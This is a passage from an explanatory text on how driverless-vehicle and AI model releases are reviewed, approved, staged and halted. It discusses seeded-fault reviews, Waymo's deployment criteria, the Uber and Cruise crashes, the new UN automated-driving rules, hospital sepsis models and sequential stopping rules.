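The objection also applies to the reviewer of a release candidate, even though Green is mainly concerned with officials who oversee individual decisions. Unlike those officials, the reviewer has days, can order more tests and can reject the whole version. But the people who checked formal rules or rated dog-breed models were also judging a system before its use, without having to react to an emergency, and they still approved faulty ones.

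Another reply is that an imperfect check is better than none, since finding 14 of 20 serious faults is useful. Green's argument applies when the developers treat the other six as if someone had found them, or accept a weaker network because "a human reviews every scenario". Johann Laux takes a middle position in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), accepting that overseers are fallible and proposing to design institutions around that expectation, as democracies do with people in power.

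Green's strongest point is the demand for evidence that human oversight works, and a shuttle company can meet that demand. The safety case should credit human review only with a detection rate measured on similar material. A person can still be responsible for the deployment decision without being counted as a reliable fault detector.

### Designing the review

The best-studied remedy is to *seed* the material with known faults. Airports already do this with Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictitious weapons into X-ray images of real bags and tells the screener afterwards. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested this on students who searched for letters. In the first experiment, with 102 participants, extra displays with known targets and feedback improved detection of the rare real targets. In another, with 160 participants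 who looked for either a T or an O, seeding only one letter did not improve detection of the other. Eye tracking of 32 people suggested that this was because they looked first at shapes that resembled the letter they had seen most often. If the transit company seeds only late braking, its reviewers may get better at noticing that but not at noticing a shuttle that blocks a wheelchair ramp.

Seeding can also make reviewers more suspicious without making them more perceptive. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one of the seven remedies Wolfe's group tried helped, which was bursts of frequent targets with feedback, and that it increased false alarms. Chen and Howe compared one searcher whose images included many seeded targets with two searchers who had none, at a similar workload. In two experiments with 34 people each, seeding tended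 to raise both correct finds and false alarms, with no convincing gain in the ability to tell targets from other images. Becker and colleagues, however, saw no increase in false alarms. Under the usual bell-curve model of detection, a shuttle reviewer who is merely more suspicious could find 17 of the 20 faults instead of 14, but would wrongly flag about 6% of the sound scenarios. This would affect the budget, because the engineers would have some 630 flags to investigate.

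Reviewers should record a *blinded judgement* before they see the network's boxes or the test software's verdict. They could watch the raw scene up to the moment of decision and write down what a safe shuttle should do before seeing what it did. The experiments on automation bias support hiding the model's answer at first. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, a study of trainee radiologists, shows why the first judgement should stay on file. Some trainees revised a rating because the AI had drawn their attention to something they had overlooked, while others did so because they trusted the AI more than themselves. When trainees changed their confidence but not their rating, the main reason was trust in the AI. A reviewer who changes a verdict should therefore have to point to something in the scene that justifies the change.

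*Risk-based sampling* gives reviewers fewer scenarios with a higher share of faults. Suppose engineers can pick 1,000 of the 10,000 scenarios, and these contain 15 of the 20 faults. With the same accuracy as before, a reviewer finds 10 or 11 of the 15 and raises about 20 false flags, so about a third of the flags are real. The higher share of faults should also weaken the low-prevalence effect. The HIGHLIGHTS experiments support selecting clips rather than showing random ones, but the shuttle's own values should not be the only criterion. Engineers can also add scenarios that could have severe consequences and scenarios in which the old and new versions behave differently.

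Reviewers also need a random sample of the remaining 9,000, in case the selection was wrong. If a reviewer checks 900 of them and notices 70% of the faults in that sample, each fault in the 9,000 has only a 7% chance of being drawn and noticed. Even if the reviewer finds nothing, the 9,000 could still contain up to about 40 faults, at 95% confidence.

Independent reviewers should not see each other's notes before they record a verdict. Becker and colleagues report that research on double reading is mixed, and a second person looking at the same dark image has the same difficulty seeing the pedestrian. The company would probably gain more from giving the second reviewer a different view, such as an overhead reconstruction from the lidar data. That reviewer could also be an AI system, if somebody has checked whether it makes errors on the same cases as the human.

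Wolfe and colleagues note that tired searchers make more errors and that performance declines over a long session, which is a sound reason to limit workload. But telling people to slow down is not enough. Becker and colleagues list several failed attempts to force a more thorough search, including a compulsory delay before answering and live feedback on which parts of an image the searcher had not yet looked at. None of these experiments show how many driving scenarios a person can safely review per day. The company can find its own limit by comparing how many seeded faults its reviewers detect in the first and fourth hours.

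Seeded faults also let the company measure each reviewer's accuracy, which is necessary because confidence was a poor guide to accuracy in the experiments on clips and formal rules. US airport screeners who fall below a set standard on the projected threats in a month must take remedial training. For the shuttles, suppose the test owner seeds 50 faults and a reviewer finds 35. The estimated detection rate is 70%, with a 95% range of roughly 56% to 81%. If the reviewer also found 14 real faults, the best estimate of the total is 14/0.70 = 20, so about six are still undiscovered. This works only if the seeded faults are about as hard to notice as the real ones. The test owner should also count false flags, since a reviewer who flags everything would find all 50 seeded faults.

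## Making the deployment decision

After testing and review, the people deciding on deployment may have a dozen reports, some encouraging and some not. In *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025) describe how the robotaxi company Waymo uses such reports to decide whether to approve a deployment. All nine work for Waymo, so this is a company's account of its own process. According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy*, the company follows this process before any major step, such as a safety-relevant software update, a new service area or a new type of vehicle.

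### Waymo's twelve criteria

The criteria fall roughly into three groups. Some concern the engineering work, some the driving, and some the problems that remain open.

| Group | Criterion | What the reviewers examine |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | System safety | Hazards from malfunctions, design weaknesses and foreseeable misuse, and what engineers have done about each |
| Engineering | Cybersecurity | How easily an attacker could get in, and how much harm could follow |
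| Engineering | Verification and validation | Whether each written requirement has passed its tests |
| Driving | Collision avoidance | Performance against a reference driver when someone else creates a conflict |
| Driving | Predicted collision risk | Expected collisions per million miles, by severity, against a human benchmark |
| Driving | Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving and vehicles that staff have to retrieve |
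| Driving | Rules of the road | Compliance with traffic law, in tests and on the road |
| Driving | Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| Driving | High severity | Performance where serious injury is possible, and how often new situations of this kind turn up |
| Open problems | Conservative severity estimates | Each software bug, judged by the worst harm it could plausibly cause |
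| Open problems | Risk management | Gaps between intended and expected behaviour, and who has accepted or resolved them |
| Open problems | Field safety | New hazards in service, and the company's ability to respond to them |

The collision avoidance tests compare the system's results with those of a reference driver in conflicts that another road user starts, such as a car pulling out. Waymo's internal reference is a model of a driver who is unimpaired and already looking at the hazard, which sets a stricter standard than an average driver would. The system's score rises when it avoids a crash that the model driver would have had, or has a milder one, and falls when it does worse than the model. Encounters with vehicles and encounters with vulnerable road users form separate groups with their own passing scores, so good results with cars cannot make up for bad ones with cyclists.

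Some criteria conflict. A shuttle that stopped for every bird would rarely hit anyone, but it would block the road and strand its passengers. A stationary vehicle on a fast road can also cause a crash, so Waymo estimates how much its improper stops add to the predicted collision rate.

The engineering criteria mostly cover whether certain work is finished, and an unfinished item does not automatically stop a release. If a requirement has not passed its tests, analysts estimate the risk. Any risk above "very low" goes into the risk management programme, and if it stays above that level after mitigation, it needs individual approval and a deadline for resolution. A release can therefore have known open problems, and an approver should read the list of these before the scores.

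Favarò and colleagues publish no numerical targets, because they want industry and regulators to agree first on what to measure. An outsider can learn what Waymo assesses but not which results would lead it to refuse a release. Waymo itself sets the targets, runs the tests and makes the decision.

### From reports to signature

Each of the twelve methods has an *owner*, an expert who is responsible for carrying it out properly. Above the owners sits a *steering committee* of senior technical and managerial staff, and above that a *Safety Board*, which is accountable for the decision. A release passes through them like this:

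1. Before the evaluation starts, the owners recommend targets. The committee turns these into formal guidance, and the Board approves or changes it.
2. Engineers evaluate the release candidate. They combine its own test results with road data from earlier versions that still behave similarly enough to be relevant.
3. Each owner writes a report on this particular release and presents it in person on the day of the review.
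4. The committee weighs the reports together and drafts a recommendation.
5. The Board decides, and sets the conditions under which the release may operate.
6. After the launch, other teams compare the vehicles' performance with the predictions behind the approval.

Parallel reviews check whether the company's staff can support the release and handle incidents. A sound vehicle can still be unfit for service, for example if nobody is on duty to move a shuttle that stops on a tram line.

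New metrics usually start out as information only and count formally in the decision after they have proved reliable. This is sensible because an untried metric can mislead. But it also gives managers some say over when an inconvenient metric starts to count, so a company that adopts this rule should record why each metric does or doesn't yet count.

A separate team writes the safety case. The team's leaders are certified safety experts who are independent of the people who developed or ran the twelve methods. The owners of those methods check that the team has described them correctly, and another internal reviewer looks for bias. Favarò and colleagues argue that this separation makes it easier to find reasons the argument might be wrong and reduces the temptation to confirm what the company already believes.

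The separation is limited, since everyone involved works for Waymo. The safety case also mainly covers whether the framework is sound and whether staff apply it properly, while the Board decides on particular releases. Favarò and colleagues do not describe the team as having a veto.

Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues (2023), in *Building a Credible Case for Safety*, acknowledge the safety researcher Nancy Leveson's related worry that people tend to assemble safety cases afterwards from favourable evidence. They hope publishing their approach will counter it. This only partly answers the worry, because a company can follow a published method and still choose which results to emphasise, and Waymo has published the method without the full case.

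### Conditions instead of a plain yes

The Board can approve a more limited release than the developers requested. Favarò and colleagues describe four ways to limit a release, and treat them as tools for controlling residual risk.

The Board can narrow the operational design domain, for example by excluding dense fog. It can cap the fleet's mileage, or allow more of the permitted mileage in some cities than in others. It can also phase the rollout by releasing to a few vehicles first, with a plan that sets the size of each step and the reasons to stop.

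A mileage cap works by limiting exposure. Suppose testing cannot rule out a rate of 2.5 injury crashes per million km for the shuttles (the figures are illustrative, as before). In a full year of service, the shuttles would travel 12 million km and could have 30 injury crashes. A cap of 200,000 km would limit the expected number to at most 2.5 × 0.2 = 0.5.

The cap limits how far the fleet drives, but a pedestrian who steps in front of a shuttle faces the same danger whether the fleet drives 200,000 km or 12 million. A cap is therefore useful when a system's risk is uncertain, because the company can learn more before it exposes many people, but it doesn't justify releasing a system whose risk is known to be too high.

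Distributing mileage raises a similar problem. Suppose the evidence supports an upper limit of one injury crash per million km in the old service area and four in a new, rainier one. If the fleet splits 200,000 km evenly, the upper limit on expected injury crashes is 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5. If it drives 180,000 km in the old area and 20,000 in the new one, the limit falls to 0.18 + 0.08 = 0.26. But each kilometre in the new area may still be four times as dangerous as one in the old area, and residents there might reasonably ask why they should accept that. Favarò and colleagues say the aim is not to disfavour any location. An approver can support that claim by setting a maximum rate for every area as well as for the total.

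### Why judgement, and what can go wrong with it

Waymo does not calculate an overall score. Favarò and colleagues think nobody can yet combine risks from so many sources into one number. The twelve results come in different forms, including crash rates, completion percentages and written assessments, and some are more mature than others. The results also overlap. A shuttle that fails to detect a child at a crossing does badly on predicted collisions, vulnerable road users and high severity, so adding up the three results would count one fault three times.

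The obvious approval formulas can pass an unsafe release or reject a sound one. Suppose a panel scores each of twelve criteria out of ten and approves any release that averages at least eight. A release that scores nine on eleven criteria and two on its behaviour near pedestrians averages 8.4 and passes. The panel could instead require every criterion to pass. But if a sound release has a 95% chance of passing each one, and the results are independent, it passes all twelve only 0.95¹² ≈ 54% of the time. The panel would reject almost half of the sound releases and would soon face pressure to loosen the criteria.

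A board that uses judgement can handle both situations. It can refuse a release because of the two, or approve one that narrowly misses a target for a harmless reason. It can also notice that three reports describe the same fault.

But the freedom to weigh criteria by judgment also lets a board find reasons for the answer it wants. No criterion at Waymo formally outranks the others, and a single failed indicator seldom decides the outcome. A board that has promised investors a launch can call a missed target an outlier, or decide that good results elsewhere outweigh it. This can happen without any member being dishonest, if they scrutinize bad results more than good ones.

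Waymo has two safeguards against this. It fixes its targets before each evaluation, and Favarò and colleagues report that single events have blocked whole deployments and restricted active ones. They do not report how often the Board has approved a release that missed a target, which would be the most useful figure for judging how well the safeguards work.

A mixed rule seems better than either extreme. The transit company could name a few results that always mean refusal, such as a missed yield at the school crossing. The panel could use its judgement on other missed targets, but it would have to write down its reasons whenever it approved the system despite one. After a year, somebody outside the panel could check how often those reasons turned out to be right.

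The lorry company Aurora bases its deployment decision on a safety case. Its published Safety Case Framework starts from the claim that its vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads, and divides this into five claims: that the vehicles are proficient, fail-safe, continuously improving and resilient, and that the company is trustworthy. Before its first driverless launch in 2025, Aurora told investors what percentage of the case it had completed for the route. This gave outsiders a figure to follow, which Waymo's process does not. But the figure measured how much of the argument Aurora had finished, and the last few per cent may contain the hardest claims. Gatik, another lorry company, has gone further towards independent review by announcing that outside firms would assess its safety case.

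### Uber's test programme before the Tempe crash

A test on a public road needs a deployment decision too, because it puts at risk people who never agreed to take part. On 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's missing alerts, mentioned earlier, were one part of the failure. In its 2019 report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) also examined how the company had managed the risks of testing.

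The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, it discarded her earlier positions and started predicting her path again. It was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

Engineers had also built in a one-second delay before emergency braking, so that false alarms would not cause violent manoeuvres. At about 70 km/h, a car covers 19 metres in that second. While the test system was driving, the Volvo's own emergency braking was off.

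Each choice was defensible if an attentive driver was ready to brake. The company assumed this without checking. In autumn 2017 it had cut the crew from two people to one. It had cameras pointing at its drivers but rarely looked at the recordings. On the night of the crash, the driver had spent much of the trip looking at a phone.

The NTSB named the driver's inattention as the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of drivers and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all of these to an inadequate safety culture. Uber's self-driving group had no safety division, no manager dedicated to assessing risk and no formal safety plan. Nobody was therefore responsible for noticing that the software depended on an alert driver while the company was making alertness less likely.

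A process like Waymo's would have required someone to report on driver attention before the company removed the second person. A board could still have ignored the report. One accident cannot show how much such a process reduces risk, but the investigators could identify the missing checks.

Arizona did not require Uber to apply for permission or to submit a plan for managing the risks. The NTSB counted the state's insufficient oversight as another contributing factor. It recommended that states require an application with such a plan, and that the federal regulator require developers to submit safety assessments, which the regulator would then evaluate.

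### The outside approver: two UN instruments

On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle forum adopted the global rules as two instruments. Their technical content is largely the same, but they belong to different treaties and have very different legal effects.

| | UN Regulation No. 185 | Global Technical Regulation No. 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 1958 Agreement | 1998 Agreement |
| Vote needed | Qualified majority | Consensus |
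| Legal effect | Binding on countries that apply it, which recognise each other's approvals | A template that each country may put into its own law |
| Who reviews the safety case | A type approval authority | Depends on the country; may be a designated assessor |
| Date | In force around 30 January 2027, unless too many countries object | Established in June 2026; each country sets its own date for applying it |

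The Regulation is not yet in force in early December 2026, because the period for objections is still running. The UN notified the treaty's members of the draft on 30 July 2026, and the Regulation counts as adopted unless more than one-fifth of them object within six months (United Nations, 2026). It enters into force on the day of adoption. Many reports give the wrong date. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, for example, UN News expected entry into force in roughly a month.

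The Global Technical Regulation takes effect differently. GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026) records that the treaty's executive committee established it at the June session. In its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), the US vehicle safety regulator, NHTSA, explains that each member country is then expected to begin its own process for adopting all or part of the text. A country that concludes it can't do so notifies the forum of the reason.

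Both instruments first require the manufacturer to have a *safety management system*, meaning clear responsibilities and working procedures for finding and controlling risks throughout the vehicle's life. Auditors check this system. Uber's test group had nothing comparable in 2018. An audit can reveal that nobody is responsible for checking whether a vehicle drives safely, but it cannot show that the vehicle does.

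The manufacturer must also show that its test tools, including the virtual ones, are credible. It must report significant safety events after release, and the vehicles must store data that investigators can use.

The authority reviews the manufacturer's evidence and runs its own *confirmatory tests*, without repeating all the manufacturer's tests. In draft guidance that GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises, assessors choose scenarios based on the system's description, its safety concept and the claims in the safety case. They may test inside the operational design domain, at its edge or outside it. For the shuttles, an assessor might check what happens when snow starts to fall halfway along a route. Assessors may use simulation for this, but they must make sure it does not share the manufacturer's mistakes.

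The draft guidance also requires the manufacturer to find the root cause of any collision that involves the system during its own road tests or the confirmatory ones. If the system contributed to the collision, the manufacturer must show before approval how it has dealt with the causes in the final version. The manufacturer should not rely only on engineers to test how the vehicle interacts with its users.

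### Type approval and self-certification

Under *type approval*, an authority examines a type of vehicle before the manufacturer may sell it. Under *self-certification*, which the United States uses, the manufacturer itself declares that its vehicles meet the federal standards, and the regulator can later investigate and require a recall. *The UN GTR for ADS*, by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, notes that countries can apply the Global Technical Regulation through either system.

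The practical difference in the US is currently larger than these definitions suggest. *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (Inside Global Tech, May 2026), a law firm's review, found that no federal safety rule for automated driving systems was in force. A manufacturer certifies the brakes and seat belts against federal standards, but there is no such standard for the automated driving. States can fill part of the gap, as California does with permits. In July 2026 NHTSA began consulting on new federal guidance, which would be voluntary. Comments are open until 31 July 2027.

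Type approval requires someone outside the company to review a system before the public is exposed to it. The approval authority has no launch date to meet, so its decision is less likely to be biased towards approval. The value of this review depends on how well the authority understands the evidence. In Europe, private testing organisations, known as technical services, may do much of the work. A 2026 EU amendment, available on EUR-Lex, lets approval authorities "or their technical services" assess fully automated vehicles against the existing specifications. Manufacturers often pay these organisations, so their independence needs checking too.

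Mutual recognition makes the competence of the authority that grants an approval especially important. During the drafting, Switzerland asked whether the Regulation's rules on authorities' competence would also apply to countries that only receive an approval. The British representative answered that they apply only to the authority that grants the approval, according to session notes in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems : Proposal for a new UN Regulation* (2026). A weak review in one country could therefore put a vehicle on the roads of many others.

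The rules also have gaps that their drafters have listed. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UK pointed out in September 2026 that some requirements in Regulation No. 185 have no matching assessment provision, and vice versa. An assessor who used only the assessment chapter could therefore miss something the manufacturer must do. The forum plans to adopt the guidance document in March 2027, after the Regulation is expected to take effect.

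Japan has raised the harder case of *end-to-end* systems, in which a single AI model handles the whole drive from perception to decision. It is difficult to see how such a model reaches a decision, reproduce its behaviour or find the root cause of an accident, yet the draft guidance expects a manufacturer to explain these things after a test collision. Japan has proposed a process for deciding whether such systems need their own requirements. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (FIA, 2026) presents the new rules as a beginning rather than as definitive validation of the technology, which seems right.

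### The adopter's own decision

A system that has passed someone else's review may still work badly for a particular buyer. Hospitals have learned this with models that predict which patients will deteriorate. The transit company faces a similar risk if it buys a shuttle that an authority abroad has approved.

The best-known example is an early version of a model from Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records. Hundreds of US hospitals had the model, which estimated each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's health system. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays.

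At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model raised alerts in 6,971 hospital stays. Only 843 of these (12%) involved sepsis, and the model missed another 1,709 sepsis cases. It flagged 183 patients with sepsis whose clinicians had not given antibiotics in time, the group an alert could have helped most.

Epic's own documents had suggested much better performance. They reported a probability of 0.76 to 0.83 that the model would score a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than one without, where 0.5 is no better than chance. The Michigan researchers found 0.63. Part of the difference may come from how each side defined sepsis and when it started measuring time. A hospital that buys the model has to judge it by the hospital's own definition of sepsis, because its doctors will act on that definition.

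Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model as a hospital would before using it. In 2022, Epic released a revised version and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data. The Michigan figures therefore describe an old model in one health system and are weak evidence about current products. They are still a good reason to test models locally, which Epic's later advice also supports.

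*Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong et al., 2025) analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 hospitals. About 65% used predictive models. Of those, 61% had checked accuracy on data from their own health system, but only 44% had checked for bias. Hospitals with higher operating margins, and those that built their own models, were more likely to test their models. Patients at poorer hospitals may therefore depend most on the supplier's performance figures.

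A later brief from the federal health IT office reported that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024, and that 82% of those hospitals evaluated it for accuracy and 74% for bias. This suggests improvement, but both surveys rely on hospitals' own reports, and a hospital can answer "yes" after either a thorough study or a quick look at a few dozen charts.

A local test need not be dangerous or very expensive. A hospital can run a model for some months without showing anyone its alerts, and compare its predictions with what happens to the patients. The transit company can have a human drive the shuttle along the six routes while the network only records what it would have done. This test has the same limitation as replayed recordings, but it can reveal when the network fails to detect people.

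The company should test what is specific to its own streets, since it cannot repeat millions of test kilometres. If the network would have yielded correctly in all of 300 crossings outside the school on route 4, the rule of three puts its failure rate there below 1% at 95% confidence. That limit may still be too high for a busy crossing, because a 1% failure rate over 200 crossings a day would mean two failures daily. The company would then need a longer test or another safeguard.

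### A decision record for the shuttles

The record below is illustrative. Ten test shuttles have driven 1.2 million km in a year without a software update, each with an attendant who could stop it. Before seeing the results, the panel set two limits on injury crashes, one for full service and one for a limited release.

| Entry | Record |
|---|---|
| Version | Release 3.2, with the compressed network on the vehicle's own computer; file fingerprints and camera calibration attached |
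| Decided by | The transit company's five-member safety panel, whose chair signs by name; no member reports to the launch manager |
| Request | 100 driverless shuttles on six routes, by day, up to 18 km/h, no snow |
| Limit for full service | Fewer than one injury crash per million km at 95% confidence. **Not met:** this needs 3 million km without an injury crash |
| Limit for a limited release | At most 0.5 expected injury crashes before the next decision, using the 95% upper bound. **Met with a cap:** the bound is 3/1.2 = 2.5 per million km, which allows 200,000 km |
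| Stopping distance | At most 8 metres. **Met on dry roads** (7.5 metres). **Not met on wet roads** (9 metres), but met there at 14 km/h (5.9 metres) |
| School crossing, route 4 | No failure to yield in 300 crossings. **Not met:** one failure |
| Human review | Reviewers found 35 of 50 seeded faults and three real ones, all on route 4; at that rate, about one more real fault may remain |
| Known gaps | No tests with children at dusk or with crowds at the Saturday market. Attendants stopped a shuttle 31 times; replays predict no injuries, but cannot show how pedestrians would have reacted |
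| Decision | **Approved with conditions.** Full service refused |
| Conditions | 20 shuttles on five routes, without route 4; no service after 4 pm in winter or past the market on Saturdays; 14 km/h on wet roads; 200,000 km in total |
| Risk accepted | While the cap lasts, people on these routes may face up to 2.5 times the crash rate allowed for full service |
| Dissent | One member voted to keep attendants on board, because the replays are weak evidence |
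| Withdrawal | The duty manager can stop all shuttles at once without asking the panel; only the panel can restart them |
| Expiry | At 200,000 km, after about a month, or on any change to the version, whichever comes first |

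## Releasing in stages and stopping when predictions fail

An approval is partly a prediction about how a version will behave in ordinary service. In a *staged release*, the company tests that prediction on a small part of the fleet and widens the release only if the results match it. Suppose the shuttles are in full service and the panel has approved a retrained version. The company first runs it without letting it control any shuttle, then in shuttles with attendants on board, then in five driverless shuttles, and finally in all 100. The fleet figures are again illustrative.

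### Shadow mode

In *shadow mode*, the new version receives live sensor data and computes what it would do while the old version drives. Engineers then examine the moments when the two differ. Because the new version's outputs don't control the shuttle, the company can run it in all 100 shuttles and collect a million km of data in a month without adding to anyone's risk. This assumes that the onboard computer can run both networks without delaying the one that drives, since a delay would increase the shuttle's stopping distance.

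Shadow mode is good at revealing people whom one version detects and the other misses, and it also exposes delays on the real hardware. But if both versions miss the same wheelchair user behind a hedge, the log shows no difference between them. Engineers can catch some of these cases by checking both versions against what the sensors recorded a few seconds later, when the person was in plain view.

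The larger weakness of shadow mode, which replayed recordings share, is that nobody in the street reacts to the new version. If the new version would have edged forward at a crossing where the old one waited, the pedestrians were still responding to a stationary shuttle. Shadow mode therefore tests single decisions much better than whole encounters.

### Supervised operation

With an attendant on board, the new version can drive and other people can respond to it. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb, Smith and colleagues, 2020) describes the same order for new places and conditions: manual driving, then automated driving with a trained operator, then driverless service. By September 2020, Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles in self-driving mode, almost all of them with a trained operator. Only 74,000 miles, or less than 0.4%, were driverless.

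Whenever an attendant takes over, nobody learns what the shuttle would have done, such as whether it would have braked in time. Waymo's engineers simulate what would have happened next, but that again requires assumptions about how the other people would have moved. Attendants may also solve problems that the driving log doesn't record, and these problems return when the attendant leaves. For example, an attendant might wave a hesitant pedestrian across or ask a passenger to sit down before the shuttle moves off.

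### A small first stage

The five driverless shuttles cover 50,000 km in their first month. If the new version causes one injury crash per million km, as predicted, the expected number of injury crashes that month is 0.05 and the chance of none is e^(−0.05) ≈ 95%. If it crashes at ten times the predicted rate, the chance of none is still e^(−0.5) ≈ 61%. A panel that initially put the probability of this higher rate at 10% should still put it at 6.6% after a month without an injury crash.

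A larger stage would be more informative but could injure more people. For a 95% chance that the worse version causes at least one injury crash, the shuttles must drive 300,000 km, in which it would cause three on average. A safer version would have to drive farther to reach the same 95% chance, but the expected number of injury crashes would still be three. The company should therefore keep the first stage small enough to limit the harm, and use events more frequent than injuries to detect a bad version.

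| Stage | Distance in a month | Injury crashes expected if the prediction is right | Injury crashes expected if the version is ten times worse | Hard brakings expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 shuttles | 50,000 km | 0.05 | 0.5 | 50 |
| 20 shuttles | 200,000 km | 0.2 | 2 | 200 |
| 100 shuttles | 1 million km | 1 | 10 | 1,000 |

Distance is also a poor measure of what a stage has tested. Five shuttles that complete their 50,000 km in August, when the school is closed, have not driven in school traffic. The plan for widening the release should specify situations as well as kilometres, for example 300 crossings outside the school and ten wet evenings.

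The other 95 shuttles are a useful comparison group while they still run the old version. If hard braking doubles in both groups, the cause is more likely to be rain or roadworks than the new software. The company should assign shuttles to routes at random, so that the new version doesn't run only on quiet routes.

Widening the release from five shuttles to 100 can create new problems. Two shuttles may meet in a narrow street and each wait for the other, or a remote operator who coped easily with five shuttles may have a queue of calls from 100.

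### Precursors that can stand in for harm

A *precursor* is an event that is more common than harm and tends to come before it. If the shuttles normally brake hard once per 1,000 km, the first stage should produce about 50 hard brakings, and a version that doubles the rate should produce about 100. Suppose the company halts the release at 65. A version with the normal rate would reach 65 by chance in about 2% of months. A version with twice the normal rate would almost always reach it, but one with 1.5 times the normal rate would stay below it about 11% of the time.

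These figures assume that the events are independent. One overhanging branch on route 2 could cause 30 hard brakings in a week, so engineers should also count the different places and causes involved.

The count can help predict injuries only if the precursor and the injury have a common cause. Detecting a pedestrian late, for example, can cause both hard braking and an injury. Hard braking for a plastic bag mostly doesn't share a cause with injuries, although a car behind may run into the shuttle. The ratio between precursors and injuries also has to stay the same from one version to the next. At the rates above, there is one injury crash per 1,000 hard brakings. If the developers then train the network to brake more smoothly, hard braking will become rarer whether or not injury crashes do.

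The measurement should also be independent of the network under test. A shuttle that fails to detect a cyclist does not brake for them, so a fall from 50 hard brakings to 20 could be as alarming as a rise to 100. The company should set a lower limit too, and use the lidar to measure how close the shuttle came to people, regardless of what the network detected.

A transit company could not confirm the ratio well from its own records, because it would have only about 12 injury crashes in a full year of service. It would do better to watch traffic violations, close passes, public complaints and other precursors that have different weaknesses.

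### Stopping rules and repeated looks

Teams will check the hard-braking count before the month is over, and repeated checks make a test for halting more likely to give a false alarm. Optional stopping distorts a test for approval in the same way. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate on a single look gives a false alarm about 14% of the time over five evenly spaced looks, and about 19% over ten. After a few false alarms, managers start to explain alarms away.

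A sequential test keeps the false-alarm rate under control. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the classic one in the 1940s. After x thousand km, a sound version should have produced about x hard brakings and a version with twice the rate about 2x. If the shuttles have recorded k of them, the evidence for the doubled rate over the normal one is

[(2x)^k e^(−2x)] / [x^k e^(−x)] = 2^k e^(−x).

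The company halts when this ratio reaches 100. A sound version has at most a 1% chance of ever being halted, however often the team checks the ratio. This means halting at 9 hard brakings in the first 1,000 km, 22 in the first 10,000 or 79 in the first 50,000. If the rate has doubled, the company halts after about 12,000 to 13,000 km on average, or roughly eight days. The company can also set a lower limit of 1/100, at which it concludes that the rate has not doubled. A sound version would reach that limit after about 15,000 km on average, but this is evidence only about its hard-braking rate, not its injury rate.

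Severe events need a simpler rule. The company is justified in halting after a single injury crash in the first 50,000 km, because the probability of one or more is 5% if the prediction is right and 39% if the version is ten times worse than predicted. It can also halt after the first failure to yield at the school crossing or the first entry into a closed road. For each such event, the written rule should state what stops (one shuttle, one route or the whole fleet) and what evidence would allow a restart.

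### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped with her underneath. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact and responded as usual by pulling over, dragging her about 6 metres at up to 11 km/h. She survived with serious injuries.

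Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles and changed it so that a car would stay where it was after a crash like this one. In its recall filing, the company estimated that without the change, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. Even at one per 10 million miles, a first stage of 50,000 km would have had about a 0.3% chance of including such a crash. Precursors would probably not have helped, since the car was right to brake hard and the danger came afterwards. Asking what the car would do with a person underneath it was the best chance of finding this fault before release.

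The aftermath damaged the company more than the software fault did. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October and accused the company of withholding footage of the dragging, an accusation Cruise disputed. Cruise then stopped driverless service everywhere, and its chief executive resigned. In November 2024 the company admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation, and a month later General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business. A regulator can let a fleet return after a fault if it trusts the company's account of what happened, but Cruise had lost that trust.

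### Waymo's software recalls

Waymo has recalled its software repeatedly. Its recalls from December 2025 to November 2026 involved faults that had passed the company's pre-release checks:

| Recall | Fault | How it came to light | Vehicles | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Cars stopped for school buses, then moved off too early | Field monitoring and a rise in such events | 3,067 | New software in November 2025 |
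| May 2026 | Cars slowed but did not stop for deep water on faster roads | One empty car drove into floodwater | 3,791 | Weather and map restrictions; final fix still in development at the time of the filing |
| July 2026 | Cars entered freeway roadworks at speed | At least 13 events in April and May | 3,871 | Freeway restrictions, then new software in June |
| November 2026 | Cars entered closed freeway lanes | 11 events in October and November | 4,488 | No freeway driving; fix in development |
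| November 2026 | Cars responded wrongly to people directing traffic | A collision after an officer was briefly hidden from view | 4,488 | New software, completed on 6 November |

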